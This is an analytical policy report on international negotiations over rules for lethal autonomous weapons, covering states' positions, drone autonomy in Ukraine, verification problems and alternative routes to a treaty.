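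| China | 7 September 2026: favours new rules for emerging technologies | No declared objection, but a narrow idea of what to ban |

Russia is the only one of the eight that said in September it saw no case for additional restrictions, but its position is less fixed than that statement suggests. In November its foreign ministry used the word "premature", which implies that the right time could come, although Russia has not said what would have to happen first. Russia also joined the consensus to elaborate an instrument, which would make little sense if existing law needed no additions.

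The United States differs from Russia, though headlines group the two together. It wants experts to spell out specific measures and says that exchanging information about national practice would help them draft an instrument. According to RBC-Ukraine, diplomats told the Guardian that the Russian delegation dragged out the November talks in bad faith while the Americans looked for a statement that everyone could accept. The United States also said that Donald Trump and Xi Jinping had discussed the need for human control over autonomous weapons at that month's APEC summit, but it did not conclude from this that states need a treaty.

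Israel's public objection is narrower. Its delegate praised the September report and offered to continue the discussion, but stressed that the outcome does not prejudge the nature of the elements. Kommersant, citing Kozyulin, reports that Israel judges a weapon's legality by the conditions of its use and the part people play, and does not consider autonomy decisive by itself. That position is compatible with detailed guidance on both conditions of use and the human role.

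The evidence for Britain, South Korea and Japan is less direct. None of the three said on 8 September that it opposed a binding treaty. Britain asked for a mandate that would "preserve the consensus", which in practice gives weight to the most reluctant states. It also declined to join the 50 states that called on 22 October for negotiations on a fixed timetable, according to Bot Mutiny. RBC-Ukraine, again citing the Guardian, reports that all three preferred a non-binding agreement in November. All three are willing to write rules, since they sponsored the draft articles of 2023. It is unclear whether they would accept binding rules if the United States did, but South Korea's and Japan's emphasis on the major powers suggests that they might.

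India is close to Singapore on this scale. It wants the agreed elements endorsed and would use further meetings to compare how governments apply them at home. It asked for more time and warned against parallel sets of rules, but did not rule out a treaty.

### China's category of "unacceptable" weapons

China's statements sound more favourable to a treaty than those of the other military powers. On 8 September it supported the "continuous development of rules for emerging technologies" within the CCW, and RBC-Ukraine lists it among the states that backed, or were ready to back, a new protocol in November. Whether the protocol would constrain Chinese weapons depends on what China would want it to ban.

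China gave its fullest answer in a working paper for the expert group in 2022, which divides autonomous weapons into unacceptable and acceptable ones. An unacceptable weapon has five characteristics:

- It carries enough explosive or other means to kill.
- No human intervenes in or controls any part of its mission.
- Nobody can stop it once it has started.
- It kills and maims regardless of the conditions, the situation or the target.
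- It learns from its surroundings and expands its abilities beyond what people expected.

China suggested that states could prohibit weapons with all five characteristics, following the example of the protocol on blinding lasers. Hardly any army would want such a weapon. The fourth characteristic, attacking regardless of the target, is alone enough to make it indiscriminate and therefore already unlawful.

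The category excludes many weapons, including the radar munition. The officer can call it back, so it lacks the third characteristic. Even without the recall link, it would lack others, because it attacks only vehicles that match its target description and its software doesn't change in flight. If the army changed that description from radar trucks to people carrying rifles, the munition would attack people and still fall outside the ban. A manufacturer could take almost any weapon out of the category by adding a working off switch.

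China's description of acceptable weapons is stricter than this might suggest. Acceptable weapons may be highly autonomous, but they must comply with the law of war, and people must always control them and be able to suspend them at any time. The munition without a recall link fails that test, so it is neither acceptable nor unacceptable, and the Chinese paper does not say what should happen to weapons in between. A treaty could forbid these weapons, which would be a demanding rule, or permit them, which would change almost nothing.

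In September 2026 China accepted the expert group's much broader characterization. The characterization only settles which weapons the discussion covers, so accepting it does not commit China to a broader ban. China could sign a binding protocol that uses its own five characteristics to define the prohibited tier and leaves every weapon it is likely to build in the regulated tier. Whether that treaty restrained anything would depend on how strict other governments could make the regulations.

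## What incentives lie behind the resistance?

A government may have reasons for opposing a treaty that it does not state, so political scientists ask what it would gain or lose under an agreement and whether its conduct fits those interests. Governments may resist rules on autonomous weapons because the weapons are useful, because nobody could check whether rivals obeyed, or because delay lets armies set the standard through the systems they deploy. The consensus rule lets one state's objection stop 127 others, but it does not make a treaty less attractive to anyone.

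### What jamming does to a drone

A pilot flies an ordinary attack drone over two radio links, one carrying commands to the drone and one carrying video back. A jammer drowns out both by transmitting noise on the same frequencies. Armies put jammers near the most valuable targets, so the links often fail in the last seconds before impact. The pilot then sees a blank screen, and the drone usually misses.

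Software that finishes the attack alone is valuable in these conditions. Suppose, with invented figures, that jamming breaks the link in 60 per cent of attacks, that pilots hit the target in 80 per cent of the others, and that every drone without a link misses. Then 32 per cent of drones hit their targets. If software completes 70 per cent of the interrupted attacks, the share rises to 74 per cent, and the army needs fewer than half as many drones per target.

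News reports use the word "autonomous" for at least three kinds of software, which differ in who picks the target.

| Software | What it does without a radio link | Who picks the target | September 2026 characterization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image-matching navigation | Compares the ground with stored pictures and steers to a preset point | Planners, before launch | Outside |
| Target lock | Follows an object that the pilot has marked | The pilot, shortly before impact | Outside |
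| Area search | Looks for objects in a stored category and attacks one | The software, within that category | Inside |

### What armies have used

The evidence is best for target lock. Valle's *Jamming tvinger frem KI-droner i Ukraina* (2026), an article in a Norwegian engineering magazine, reports that in June 2026 Ukrainian pilots still flew their drones by hand while neural networks recognised objects and steered the last stretch. HuffPost's *Ucrania combate con drones que siguen solos hasta el objetivo* relays a description of the function that Dmytro Zhluktenko, a former drone pilot who is now an analyst in a Ukrainian drone regiment, gave Business Insider that summer. The pilot marks a target on the screen, and the drone keeps following it if the signal fails. Jamming can cause such a failure, and so can a steep dive that breaks the drone's satellite connection. Zhluktenko said that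 all systems in use keep significant human involvement, especially in the choice of target.

He is a good source on how the function works and why pilots want it, but a weaker one on "all systems", because one analyst cannot know what every unit does and Ukraine benefits from appearing careful. Target lock also means nobody can stop the attack once the link is lost, so the pilot's earlier decision does not protect a civilian who then steps in front of the target.

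Ukraine's account of its June 2025 Operation Spiderweb describes more autonomy. Trucks carried drones close to Russian airfields. Drones that lost their signal continued along planned routes, and their warheads activated automatically when they detected their targets, according to the Bulgarian site Dnes.bg. People chose the airfields and the routes, but it is unclear from the account whether a person also chose each aircraft.

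Russia has put much of its effort into navigation. In October 2026, *Russia equips Geran attack drones with image-based navigation using Google map imagery* (Murdoch, 2026) reported that the long-range Geran drones had become less dependent on satellite signals that Ukraine can jam. One image-based system, Susanin, photographs the terrain and corrects the route towards a preset point, according to Fakti.bg's *New Russian technology poses a serious challenge for Ukraine*. On 2 December, Russian drones struck Kyiv in daylight. Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's president, said jamming had blocked both satellite navigation and radio control over the city, so Russia was hitting it virtually "at random" with autonomous guidance, according to UNN's *Kyiv is being shelled "at random" using an autonomous guidance system*. The mayor counted 13 civilians killed over two days.

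If Beskrestnov is right, nobody was steering those drones at the end of their flights. That does not show that their software selected targets, because a drone that hit a shopping centre may have been navigating to a preset point and missed.

Claims that Russian drones select their own targets are recent. Around the turn of 2025, Kyiv Post's *Russian AI Drone Swarm?* judged that Russia could not yet combine autonomous navigation with target recognition. By September 2026, the Russian military expert Yuri Knutov was claiming that the jet-powered Geran-5 could identify and select targets by itself, according to CNA's *Russia’s new jet‑powered drones mark latest evolution in air war above Ukraine*. In December, the Ukrainian analyst Oleh Katkov also said in 24 Канал's *Ориентируются без GPS и атакуют гражданские объекты* that the weapon searches a given area for targets listed in a database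 and attacks without an operator.

Knutov may want to advertise the weapon, and Katkov may want to condemn it. Rob Lee of the Foreign Policy Research Institute, an American think tank, has less reason to exaggerate. According to the Ukrainian site OBOZ.UA, he wrote that some of the AI-equipped drones Russia sends against Zaporizhzhia and Kyiv operate fully autonomously, while others combine remote and automatic control. His statement is the most useful of the three, but outside analysts work mainly from wreckage and video, which rarely show whether anyone approved a strike.

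Individual attacks are even harder to confirm. The opinion article *How Russia Developed the First Killer AI Drone* (Dubow, 2026) describes a drone that chose its targets without a link to its operator and killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026. In March, the Ukrainian outlet Defense Express made a similar claim about a Lancet drone found in central Kyiv, according to Mediafax's *Mister. O dronă care nu putea fi lansată din Rusia și Belarus*. Beskrestnov replied that a Lancet cannot fly that far, so a larger drone may have carried it. Ukrainian officials had the wreckage but were still unsure how the drone had reached the city.

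The evidence from an older case in Libya has the same gap. In March 2021 a UN panel of experts reported that forces allied with the Tripoli government had used Turkish Kargu-2 drones and other weapons against retreating troops the year before. The panel called the drones lethal autonomous weapons and wrote that they were "programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity" to an operator. It described what the drones could do, but did not identify an attack carried out without an operator or anyone killed in one. Many newspapers nonetheless took the report as describing the first killing by an autonomous weapon.

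### How far military value explains the votes

Jamming explains why armies want some autonomy better than it explains resistance to a treaty. Armies most often respond to jamming with autonomous navigation and target lock. Both fall outside the September characterization, so a protocol based on that text would let Russia and Ukraine keep them.

Armies can also defeat jamming without autonomy. Some drones trail a fibre-optic cable that carries the pilot's commands, so there is no radio signal to jam. These make up 70 per cent of the drones that Ukraine's National Guard uses, up from about a fifth, according to *20% to 70%* (Vivdych, 2026). The cable limits a drone's range, so it does not help with a strike on a city hundreds of kilometres away.

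The military case is mixed for weapons that search an area, which are the ones a treaty would restrict. They could reduce the need for operators as well as radio links, since one person could send out many drones without guiding each to its target. But Lee warned that Russian target recognition produces many false positives and should not be used without a human. An expert quoted in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* pointed out that a drone flying 200 kilometres by itself could develop a fault and endanger its own side. Commanders have reason to worry about that risk to their own forces, whatever the law requires.

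The votes only partly fit this explanation. Russia, the United States and Israel all develop such weapons and voted against the October 2026 resolution. But Burundi voted against the 2025 text with no obvious weapon of its own to protect. France and Germany have large arms industries, yet said they were ready to negotiate. Ukraine needs protection from jamming as much as any state, yet it is not on the diplomats' list of states that resisted binding rules. Russia's reluctance also dates from 2016, well before the present contest between drones and jammers.

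The opponents may share a wish to keep their options open. Even a government without a good area-search weapon today can fear renouncing such weapons before its rivals do. That fear can also lead states to abandon restrictions they once accepted. Some European governments have recently left the mine-ban treaty over Russian threats, according to Le Poidevin's *Progress on rules for lethal autonomous weapons urgently needed* (2026).

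### A setting that inspectors cannot see

The radar munition from the earlier example has the same camera, processor and warhead whether it waits for the officer's approval or attacks by itself. The difference may be one line in a settings file. An inspector could not see that difference by opening the casing, and reading the software would show only what the army had installed that day. *Autonomous weapons systems and changing norms in international relations* (Bode and Huelss, 2018) describes many existing weapons as "only a software update away" from greater autonomy.

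Controlling the parts would not help much either. According to *Ukraine Drone Brief* (Kryzhanivska, 2026), Russia's guidance systems run on a Raspberry Pi, a small civilian computer, or on a Chinese equivalent that costs about $100. Schools and hobbyists buy the same boards. This overlap with civilian uses also worries India, and *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) treats it as a general dilemma for arms control.

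*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) explains why states often refuse more intrusive inspections. In its model, one state could arm and another monitors it. For a deal to be possible, monitoring must reveal enough to deter cheating (transparency) but not so much that the monitoring state can exploit what it learns (security). If deterring cheating requires more openness than is safe, no deal is possible, even though both sides would save money by not arming.

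They express the transparency requirement roughly as follows:

*δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλ(W − V) − k*

The right side is the temptation to cheat. Here *λ* is the chance that a secret attempt to arm succeeds within one period, and *k* is the cost of the attempt. *W* is what the newly armed state could get from a conflict, and *V* is what it would get if the deal collapsed. The left side is what a state that cheats could lose. *S* is the largest reward the other state can offer for compliance, and *τ* is the chance that monitoring detects an attempt before it succeeds. The discount factor *δ* reflects that states value future benefits less than present ones.

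Almost every term in the model works against an agreement to limit autonomy. An army that owns the hardware can switch modes quickly and cheaply, so *λ* is high and *k* is low. Autonomy's resemblance to civilian technology lowers *τ*. Coe and Vaynman make a similar comparison between warships, which are large and distinctive, and cyber weapons, which are neither. Their model understates the problem because it assumes that everyone learns at once when an attempt to arm succeeds. That assumption suits a new fleet, but an army could run its munitions in a forbidden mode for years without anyone outside noticing.

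The security requirement is just as hard to meet. To prove that the munition cannot attack without approval, the army would have to show inspectors the guidance software. The inspectors could then learn which objects the munition recognises and which decoys would fool it. Coe and Vaynman find the same problem in Iraq after 1991, where Saddam Hussein's government obstructed inspectors because it feared that the United States would use what they saw to overthrow it.

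### A small model of compliance

A simpler calculation, which is only an illustration, shows how much detection a treaty would need. Suppose a state gains *g* if it cheats unnoticed and loses *c* if others catch it, and that they catch it with probability *d*. Compliance is worth zero. Cheating is then worth, on average:

*(1 − d)g − dc*

The state complies if this is negative, so the detection rate *d* must exceed *g/(g + c)*. With *g* = 3 and a penalty *c* of 1, *d* must exceed 0.75. If the penalty rises to 3, *d* must exceed 0.5. If it falls to 0.25, *d* must exceed about 0.92.

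Sceptics of arms control expect states to face little penalty for cheating. NIPP (2026), an American think tank, argues that Washington is usually reluctant to confront opponents who break agreements because it wants to protect the negotiating process. The CCW has no inspectorate, and a state that cheated could always claim that a human operator had approved the strike.

Inspectors could try to raise *d* with repeated visits. If each visit had an independent 10 per cent chance of exposing a violation, 14 visits would bring the total chance above 0.75. At 1 per cent per visit, which may still be too high an estimate for a hidden software setting, they would need 138 visits. Each visit would also give the inspectors another look at the army's secrets.

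Armies could reveal less by keeping logs. In 2013 the physicists Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed that armies keep a cryptographically protected record of each attack, including the operator's commands. The army could compute a short code from the record and deposit it with an international body. The code would reveal nothing about the attack, but if anyone later altered the record, the two would no longer match. If a strike came under suspicion, the army would disclose the record of that strike and keep the rest secret.

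This would address tampering after the event, but it would not show that the record was true when the army made it, since software can write "operator approved" when no operator was there. An army could also fail to record its worst attacks. A munition that explodes on impact destroys its log, and jamming can stop it from sending a copy first, so the record would be poorest for attacks under jamming. Even an accurate log shows only that someone pressed a button, not whether they understood what was on the screen.

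These difficulties are serious, but they do not seem to drive the opposition. Opponents do not include verification among their main public arguments. The United States proposed guidelines, which nobody would inspect either. Russia and the United States both joined the protocol on blinding lasers, which has no inspectors. Some delegations also objected to requiring that weapons be traceable, the provision closest to a duty to keep logs. A government worried mainly about cheating would have reason to defend that provision.

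A less openly stated motive may follow from the model. The chance of detection differs between countries, because journalists, courts and legislators expose some governments more than others. With *g* = 3 and *c* = 1, a state with an 80 per cent chance of detection would comply, while a rival with a 30 per cent chance would cheat. An American official might therefore oppose a treaty, expecting it to restrain the United States more than Russia. This would explain the American preference for guidelines, but not Russia's refusal to accept the word "negotiate".

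Weak verification does not always prevent agreement, either. In a 2026 book, Vaynman argues that domestic political change, such as a change of leader, can make arms control possible, and that states that had relied on informal understandings may then choose agreements with light monitoring.

### One objection among 128

Even if nearly every government found a treaty attractive, the CCW could still fail to adopt one. Suppose each of its 128 parties accepts a proposal with probability 0.99, independently of the others. The chance that all of them accept is:

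*0.99¹²⁸ ≈ 0.28*

The proposal fails almost three times out of four, even though each state is nearly certain to agree. For an even chance of success, each state would have to accept with a probability of about 0.995.

Governments influence each other's decisions. Allies consult each other, regional groups agree on positions, and a hesitant state can stay silent if a bolder one has already objected. Suppose that 120 states are certain to accept and the other eight each accept with probability 0.85. The chance that all eight accept is about 27 per cent if they decide separately, but 85 per cent if they always move together. Winning over the leader of such a group may therefore achieve more than persuading a dozen undecided governments elsewhere.

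The states also differ far more in their willingness to accept than a uniform probability of 0.99 allows. If 127 were certain to accept and one had a probability of 0.28, the proposal would be as likely to succeed as in the first calculation. November 2026 looks more like this second case. Most of the parties had said they were ready to negotiate, and only Russia publicly held out.

The probability can also change, because diplomats rewrite a proposal until the last objector accepts it, as they did when they replaced "negotiate" with "elaborate". Even a state that mildly opposes a proposal therefore has a reason to seem unwilling to compromise, because it can win concessions by holding out.

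Military value may explain why Russia objects to a treaty, but its objection was decisive only because the CCW requires consensus. Under majority voting, the parties would probably have opened negotiations in November, even though Russia's reasons for objecting would have been the same. Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) counts 130 countries that support a binding instrument. The General Assembly offers a rough comparison, because five opponents could not stop its October resolution on negotiations.

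### Norms made by practice

Bode and Huelss offer another explanation, in which delay itself changes the outcome. They argue that norms emerge from how armed forces design, test and use weapons, as well as from public debate, where scholars usually look for them. They distinguish *fundamental* norms, about what is morally right, from *procedural* norms, about what works efficiently in an organisation. A fundamental norm is that people must control the use of force, while a procedural norm might be that one supervisor with a stop button is enough for a particular gun. If armies follow that procedural norm for long enough, it may come to define what people mean by "control", without any diplomat having agreed to it.

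Bode and Watts (2021) draw their main evidence from air defence. For *Meaning-less Human Control*, they catalogued 28 air-defence systems and studied accidents involving four of them. At least 89 armed forces use systems of this kind. In automatic mode, several short-range systems, including the Dutch Goalkeeper and the Russian Pantsir-S1, reportedly take about six seconds from detecting a target to engaging it. The Russian S-400 takes an estimated 9 or 10 seconds and can reportedly engage up to 36 targets at once. Bode and Watts conclude that operators have moved from active control to passive supervision, a role that is both minimal and impossibly complex. They add that states have come to treat this as normal.

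The six-second figure is good evidence that an operator cannot deliberate about each target in automatic mode, but weaker evidence of what crews normally do. Bode and Watts relied on public sources, including manufacturers' advertising. They describe their entries as indicative rather than definite, and warn that an army may have an automatic mode without using it.

Jason Highley, a US Navy commander, criticised the argument in a Strategic Studies Quarterly review of Bode and Huelss's 2022 book, *Autonomous Weapons Systems and International Norms*. He wrote that human error was a root cause of every failure they examined, so automation might have prevented some of them, and that they ignored the far more common successes. He also argued that Aegis, an American naval system, fights exactly as people have prescribed, and that its crew can find out afterwards why it acted.

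Highley's point about successes is fair, and the way researchers gather evidence makes the problem worse. Bode found that major failures often prompted more people to speak and more reports to appear, according to ERC's *How AI is reshaping the rules of war*, so the public record contains more about systems that went wrong. But Highley's reply about human error does not refute the main claim. If a system gives its operator a few seconds and an ambiguous display, a wrong decision is both a human error and a product of the design. Comparing the accident rates of such systems and manual ones would not show whether armies have lowered their standard of control.

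The Geneva record gives the theory some support. When Singapore opposed a demand for constant control in September 2026, it cited air defence, so an existing practice helped to limit a general rule. But Singapore made its case openly, and other delegations could answer it. According to the Asser Institute's *DILEMA Lecture by Dr Ingvild Bode*, Bode has argued that the talks ignored the emerging standard or endorsed it without examining its content. This describes the September session less well than earlier ones.

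Practice can also raise the standard. Zhluktenko describes Ukrainian drones for which a person marks the target and software only finishes the attack. This is a higher standard than area search, and if most armies adopted it, treaty supporters could cite it as proof that a stricter rule is workable. Russian use of area search would push toward a lower standard.

If Bode and Huelss are right, a state with advanced weapons can gain from talks that continue without a result, because its own practice gradually becomes normal. Russia's procedural objections and the American proposal of five more years are consistent with such a strategy, although neither government has described it and both have other reasons to go slowly. The strategy would also be risky, because rivals and armed groups can adopt the same practice when the guidance computer costs about $100. A government that had delayed rules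 to protect its lead would then face the weapons itself.

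## Could willing states make a treaty without the opponents?

Any group of states can write a treaty on autonomous weapons among themselves, as others did on anti-personnel mines in 1997 and on cluster munitions in 2008. The treaty would not bind Russia or the United States unless they joined. Earlier bans changed what their members did and had some influence on outsiders, but several members have recently left because they feared a war. Willing states have three routes to a treaty.

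| Route | Who can start it | How participants adopt the text | What opponents can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conference under Article 8 of the CCW | 65 of the 128 parties | By consensus, on the usual reading | Block the protocol |
| Conference convened by the General Assembly | A majority in the Assembly, or two thirds if members treat the question as important | By the rule that the resolution or the conference sets | Vote against, or refuse to join |
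| Stand-alone process | Any state willing to host it | By the rule that the participants choose | Stay away |

### A protocol under Article 8

The expert group and the Review Conference need consensus to open negotiations, but Article 8 of the United Nations' *Convention on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Certain Conventional Weapons* (1980), the CCW's founding text, does not require consensus. It says that "any High Contracting Party may propose additional protocols" at any time. The UN Secretary-General then asks all the parties for their views. If "a majority, that shall not be less than eighteen of the High Contracting Parties" agrees, he must promptly convene "a conference to which all States shall be invited".

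With 128 parties, a majority is 65. The minimum of eighteen mattered only in the early years, since the convention needed twenty members to enter into force. In August 2026 Stop Killer Robots recommended this procedure as a fallback if the Review Conference failed to agree on negotiations. A month later, according to a UN transcript, Panama suggested exploring it and pointed to a working paper by Belgium, France, Germany and Singapore that mentioned the option.

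The 70 parties that were ready to negotiate in September could therefore call a conference, and Russia could not prevent it. But they are only five more than the number required, and a party that does not answer the Secretary-General's letter has not agreed, so the conference would not go ahead if six of them did not reply. Germany might be one of the six. Its foreign ministry said it would join negotiations on a binding protocol "capable of consensus", according to *Verhandlungen über Killer-Roboter* on the German news site heise online.

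Any state could still block a new protocol at a conference, because under Article 8 new protocols are "adopted in the same manner as this Convention", and states adopted the convention by consensus. States outside the CCW could also participate fully, which would add potential objectors. Lawyers for the willing states could argue that "manner" does not mean consensus and that the general law of treaties applies instead, which lets a conference adopt a text by a two-thirds vote unless it chooses another rule. But the CCW's parties have adopted every protocol by consensus. If they adopted one over Russia's objection, they would probably spend years arguing over whether it belonged to the convention.

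Supporters could therefore use Article 8 to start negotiations, but it gives them no reliable way to finish them. They would get a conference with the task of producing a protocol, which they failed to get in November, and opponents would have to reject a finished text in public. If the conference adopted a protocol, the protocol would enter into force six months after twenty states had accepted it.

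### A conference convened by the General Assembly

The CCW's preamble notes that the General Assembly may examine whether to broaden the convention's prohibitions. The Assembly can also convene a separate treaty conference by an ordinary vote. The conference's outcome depends largely on its decision rule, as two earlier treaties show.

The UN General Assembly required the negotiators of the Arms Trade Treaty to work by consensus, and Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked the final text in March 2013. Supporters took the same text to the Assembly, which adopted it five days later by 154 votes to 3, with 23 abstentions. In December 2016, the Assembly voted 113 to 35 to open negotiations on a treaty banning nuclear weapons, this time without requiring consensus. The negotiating conference adopted that treaty in July 2017 by 122 votes to 1.

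Supporters of rules on autonomous weapons could copy either example. If an objection blocks a draft in Geneva in 2028, they could put it to a vote in New York as a separate treaty instead of a CCW protocol. In December 2025, 138 states voted for the paragraph on future negotiations, more than the 113 that voted to open the nuclear talks. But that paragraph, like the resolution of October 2026, directed the work to the CCW. A resolution that moved the talks to New York would lose some of those votes.

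### A stand-alone process

The third route needs only a government willing to invite others. In November 2006 the CCW's Third Review Conference failed to agree on negotiations over cluster munitions, which scatter many small bombs over a wide area. Norway announced plans for its own conference. The following February, 46 states met in Oslo and pledged to ban the cluster munitions most dangerous to civilians, as France (2007) reported in a working paper for the CCW. After more meetings, negotiators adopted the treaty in Dublin in May 2008.

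The hosts of such a process can restrict full participation to states that accept its aim, so opponents cannot weaken the draft during negotiations. The participants also decide how many ratifications the treaty needs to take effect. The mine treaty required 40 and the cluster munitions treaty 30.

A separate treaty also needs its own meetings and staff, which its members have to pay for. A paper prepared for the review conference of the Convention on Cluster Munitions (2026) reports that about 61 of the convention's more than 110 members contribute to its support unit's budget each year, and that late and partial payments make the income hard to predict. A CCW protocol could use the CCW's existing staff.

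### What four earlier bans achieved

| Ban | Forum | Members | Military value | Verification | Main states outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blinding lasers, 1995 | CCW | 111 | Low | No inspections | Mostly states outside the CCW, such as Iran and North Korea |
| Anti-personnel mines, 1997 | Stand-alone, led by Canada | 161 | Moderate, mainly for defending borders | Members report each year, and mines leave physical evidence | United States, Russia, China, India, Pakistan, Israel, both Koreas |
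| Cluster munitions, 2008 | Stand-alone, led by Norway | More than 110 | High against scattered troops and vehicles | Members report each year, and unexploded bomblets leave physical evidence | United States, Russia, China, India, Israel, Ukraine, Turkey |
| Nuclear weapons, 2017 | General Assembly conference | More than 70 | Very high | Inspectors can check nuclear material, but states hide warhead designs | All nine nuclear-armed states and all of NATO |

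The ban on blinding lasers has held well. All five permanent members of the Security Council joined it, and no army is known to have adopted such lasers as standard weapons. But the states gave up little, since an army can disable enemy soldiers in many other ways. The Pentagon had renounced blinding lasers in September 1995, a few weeks before the parties adopted the protocol, so the ban partly confirmed a decision the most important military power had already made.

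On 3 May 1996 the CCW's parties amended their mine protocol, according to the *Final Report of the Review Conference*. The amended protocol restricted anti-personnel mines but did not ban them. That October the Canadian foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited governments to return to Ottawa in December 1997 to sign a complete ban, and 122 did. The United States had taken part in the final negotiations and asked for an exception for the Korean peninsula. The other governments refused, and the United States did not join. Under a consensus rule, those governments would have had to accept the exception or go without a treaty.

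Members of the mine ban treaty have destroyed more than 55 million mines. Recorded casualties from mines and other explosive remnants fell from about 9,000 in 1999 to under 3,500 in 2013, although the end of several wars and better-funded clearance also contributed. Casualties have since risen, to more than 6,000 in 2024.

The treaty probably influenced some non-members too. The United States gradually stopped deploying such mines and reduced its stocks, according to the NPR report *U.N. talks seek to rein in 'killer robots'* (WGCU, 2026). Singapore stopped exporting them. But in November 2024 the United States agreed to send anti-personnel mines to Ukraine, and Russia has laid its own there on a large scale.

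The cluster munitions ban shows the same pattern. Members finished destroying their declared stocks in 2023, when Peru destroyed the last of them. Textron, then the last American manufacturer, announced in 2016 that it would stop making cluster munitions, citing falling orders and the political climate. But the United States began supplying them to Ukraine in July 2023, and both sides have fired them in that war. According to another 2026 paper for the Convention on Cluster Munitions, states continue to use, transfer and produce the weapons, and fewer new members are joining.

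In November 2007, nine months after the Oslo meeting, the CCW's parties agreed to negotiate their own agreement on cluster munitions. The final draft, in 2011, would have banned cluster munitions made before 1980 and allowed armies to keep many newer ones. The United States supported it, but about fifty states, many of them members of the new treaty, rejected it because it would have given legal cover to weapons that treaty had just banned. Supporters of a strong treaty can therefore also use the consensus rule to block a weak one.

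**Nuclear weapons.** The nuclear ban has had the least effect on outsiders. No nuclear-armed state has joined it or reduced its arsenal because of it. The treaty's supporters hope to make nuclear weapons less acceptable over time, and some banks and pension funds have stopped investing in companies that help produce them. But a government that thinks its survival depends on nuclear weapons will not give them up because others have banned them.

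Four cases are too few to separate the effect of the forum from the effect of the weapon. Only the blinding-laser ban came out of a consensus forum, and the military powers may have let it through because the lasers mattered so little to them. Comparing the other three is more informative. Membership fell as the weapons' military value rose, with fewer states giving up cluster munitions than mines and fewer still accepting the nuclear ban.

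### The states that left

Five European states have left the mine treaty: Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania in December 2025, Finland in January 2026 and Poland in February. The treaty had 166 members before they left. Lithuania had already left the cluster munitions treaty in March 2025, the first country to do so.

All five share a border with Russia, which belongs to neither treaty. Their defence ministers wanted the option of mining those borders, and argued that Russia's invasion of Ukraine had greatly increased the threat. Norway also borders Russia and has stayed in both treaties, so fear of a neighbour does not by itself make a state leave.

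The five states that left made up only 3 per cent of the membership, but they had some of the strongest military reasons to want mines. A ban is easy to keep for a state that does not expect an invasion, and most of the remaining 161 members have never had their commitment tested in this way.

A member can leave the mine treaty with six months' notice, but if it is at war when the six months end, it remains bound until the war is over. Oddly, this let the five states leave in peacetime as they prepared for a possible attack, but kept Ukraine bound while it was already under attack. Ukraine instead told the UN in July 2025 that it was suspending the treaty, which the text does not provide for. The CCW requires a year's notice and has a similar rule for states at war.

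A treaty on autonomous weapons would face the same pressure if a member's neighbour had not joined and fielded drones that hunted for targets by themselves. The member could respond with jammers or human-directed drones. If those proved inadequate, it would have a strong reason to leave the treaty.

Article 7 of the CCW could reduce the pressure, because it makes a protocol apply between the parties that have accepted it. If Finland joined a protocol on autonomous weapons and Russia did not, the protocol would not bind Finland's conduct towards Russia in a war between them unless Russia accepted and applied the same rules. The ordinary law of war would still apply. The mine treaty, by contrast, forbids members to use mines "under any circumstances", whatever the enemy does.

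Exposed states would find a reciprocal treaty easier to join and would have less reason to leave it. But it would give civilians no extra protection in a war like the one between Russia and Ukraine unless both sides had joined. Drafters of a stand-alone treaty could choose either model, or they could ban the worst weapons in every war and apply the other rules only between members.

Of the five states that left the mine treaty, at least Finland still supports new rules on autonomous weapons. In November 2025, while its withdrawal was pending, it was named in a joint paper submitted by Brazil, Belgium, Ireland, Norway and Switzerland (2025) among the states that considered the draft elements ready for negotiation. The other four were not listed, and Poland abstained on the General Assembly resolution a few weeks later. Finland's example suggests that a government can reject a ban on one weapon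 as too dangerous and still want rules on another, perhaps because the two-tier approach would let it keep most autonomous defences.

### The case for leaving the consensus forum

Campaigners have argued for going ahead without the opponents because any state can veto an agreement in the CCW. After the Review Conference of 2021, a Stop Killer Robots representative called the CCW a "dead end", according to Stern's *Internationale Gemeinschaft scheitert mit Ächtung sogenannter Killer-Roboter*. He wanted willing states to agree first and then put pressure on the rest, as willing states had largely done with mines. By August 2026 Stop Killer Robots was again asking for a CCW protocol, but said that starting negotiations mattered more than where they took place. It argued that if some states refused, "those that still value international law must undertake it nevertheless".

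Outside the CCW, the drafters could also restore provisions that were removed from the consensus text in September, such as the rules on manufacture and transfer and the requirement of predictability. They could ban weapons that target people, a ban the main military powers would probably never accept in Geneva.

Others would use a separate process to speed up the UN talks. An article on the German legal site Völkerrechtsblog recommends starting complementary discussions outside the UN to create pressure for progress within it. The history of cluster munitions gives this some support. The CCW's parties refused to negotiate in November 2006, the Oslo meeting took place three months later, and by the next November the parties had agreed to negotiate. Other things changed that year too, but the sequence suggests that the outside pressure had an effect. The CCW talks still did not produce a text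 that supporters of a ban could accept.

The threat that some states will leave the talks may already have had some influence. In March 2026 the expert group's chair, In den Bosch, warned Le Poidevin of Reuters that some countries might pursue a breakaway treaty if the parties could not agree.

### The case for staying

France (2024) wrote that finishing the process begun in the CCW offered the best chance of an effective framework. Most of the governments that defend the forum say that it brings the main military powers together with everyone else. At the preparatory meeting of September 2026, Russia called discussion in any other forum counterproductive, and Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and the United States also favoured the CCW.

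These governments favor the CCW for different reasons. A government that does not want a treaty may prefer the CCW because it can block one there, so its preference is poor evidence that the forum would produce better rules. South Africa's support is more persuasive because it wants negotiations. According to the United Nations, its delegate asked for "a clear negotiating mandate" and warned in the same speech against moving the talks outside the convention.

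Brazil, a leading supporter of a treaty, would also be hard to recruit. It told the same meeting that the CCW "offers the best path" to rules but that the goal could not wait indefinitely. In November its ambassador, Frederico Meyer, complained that "technology is moving faster than diplomacy", according to an Associated Press report published by WFTV as *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*. But Brazil has never joined the cluster munitions treaty, and it objected at the time that the Oslo process took place outside the UN.

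The number of states ready to negotiate is a poor predictor of how many would join a breakaway process. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) quotes a joint statement in which the first 42 of them declared themselves ready for negotiations "within the CCW". Midway through the November conference, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favour of a binding instrument (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*), but those states had not agreed to leave the CCW either. A breakaway process can still start small and grow, as the Oslo process did when it went from 46 states to more than 100 in 15 months.

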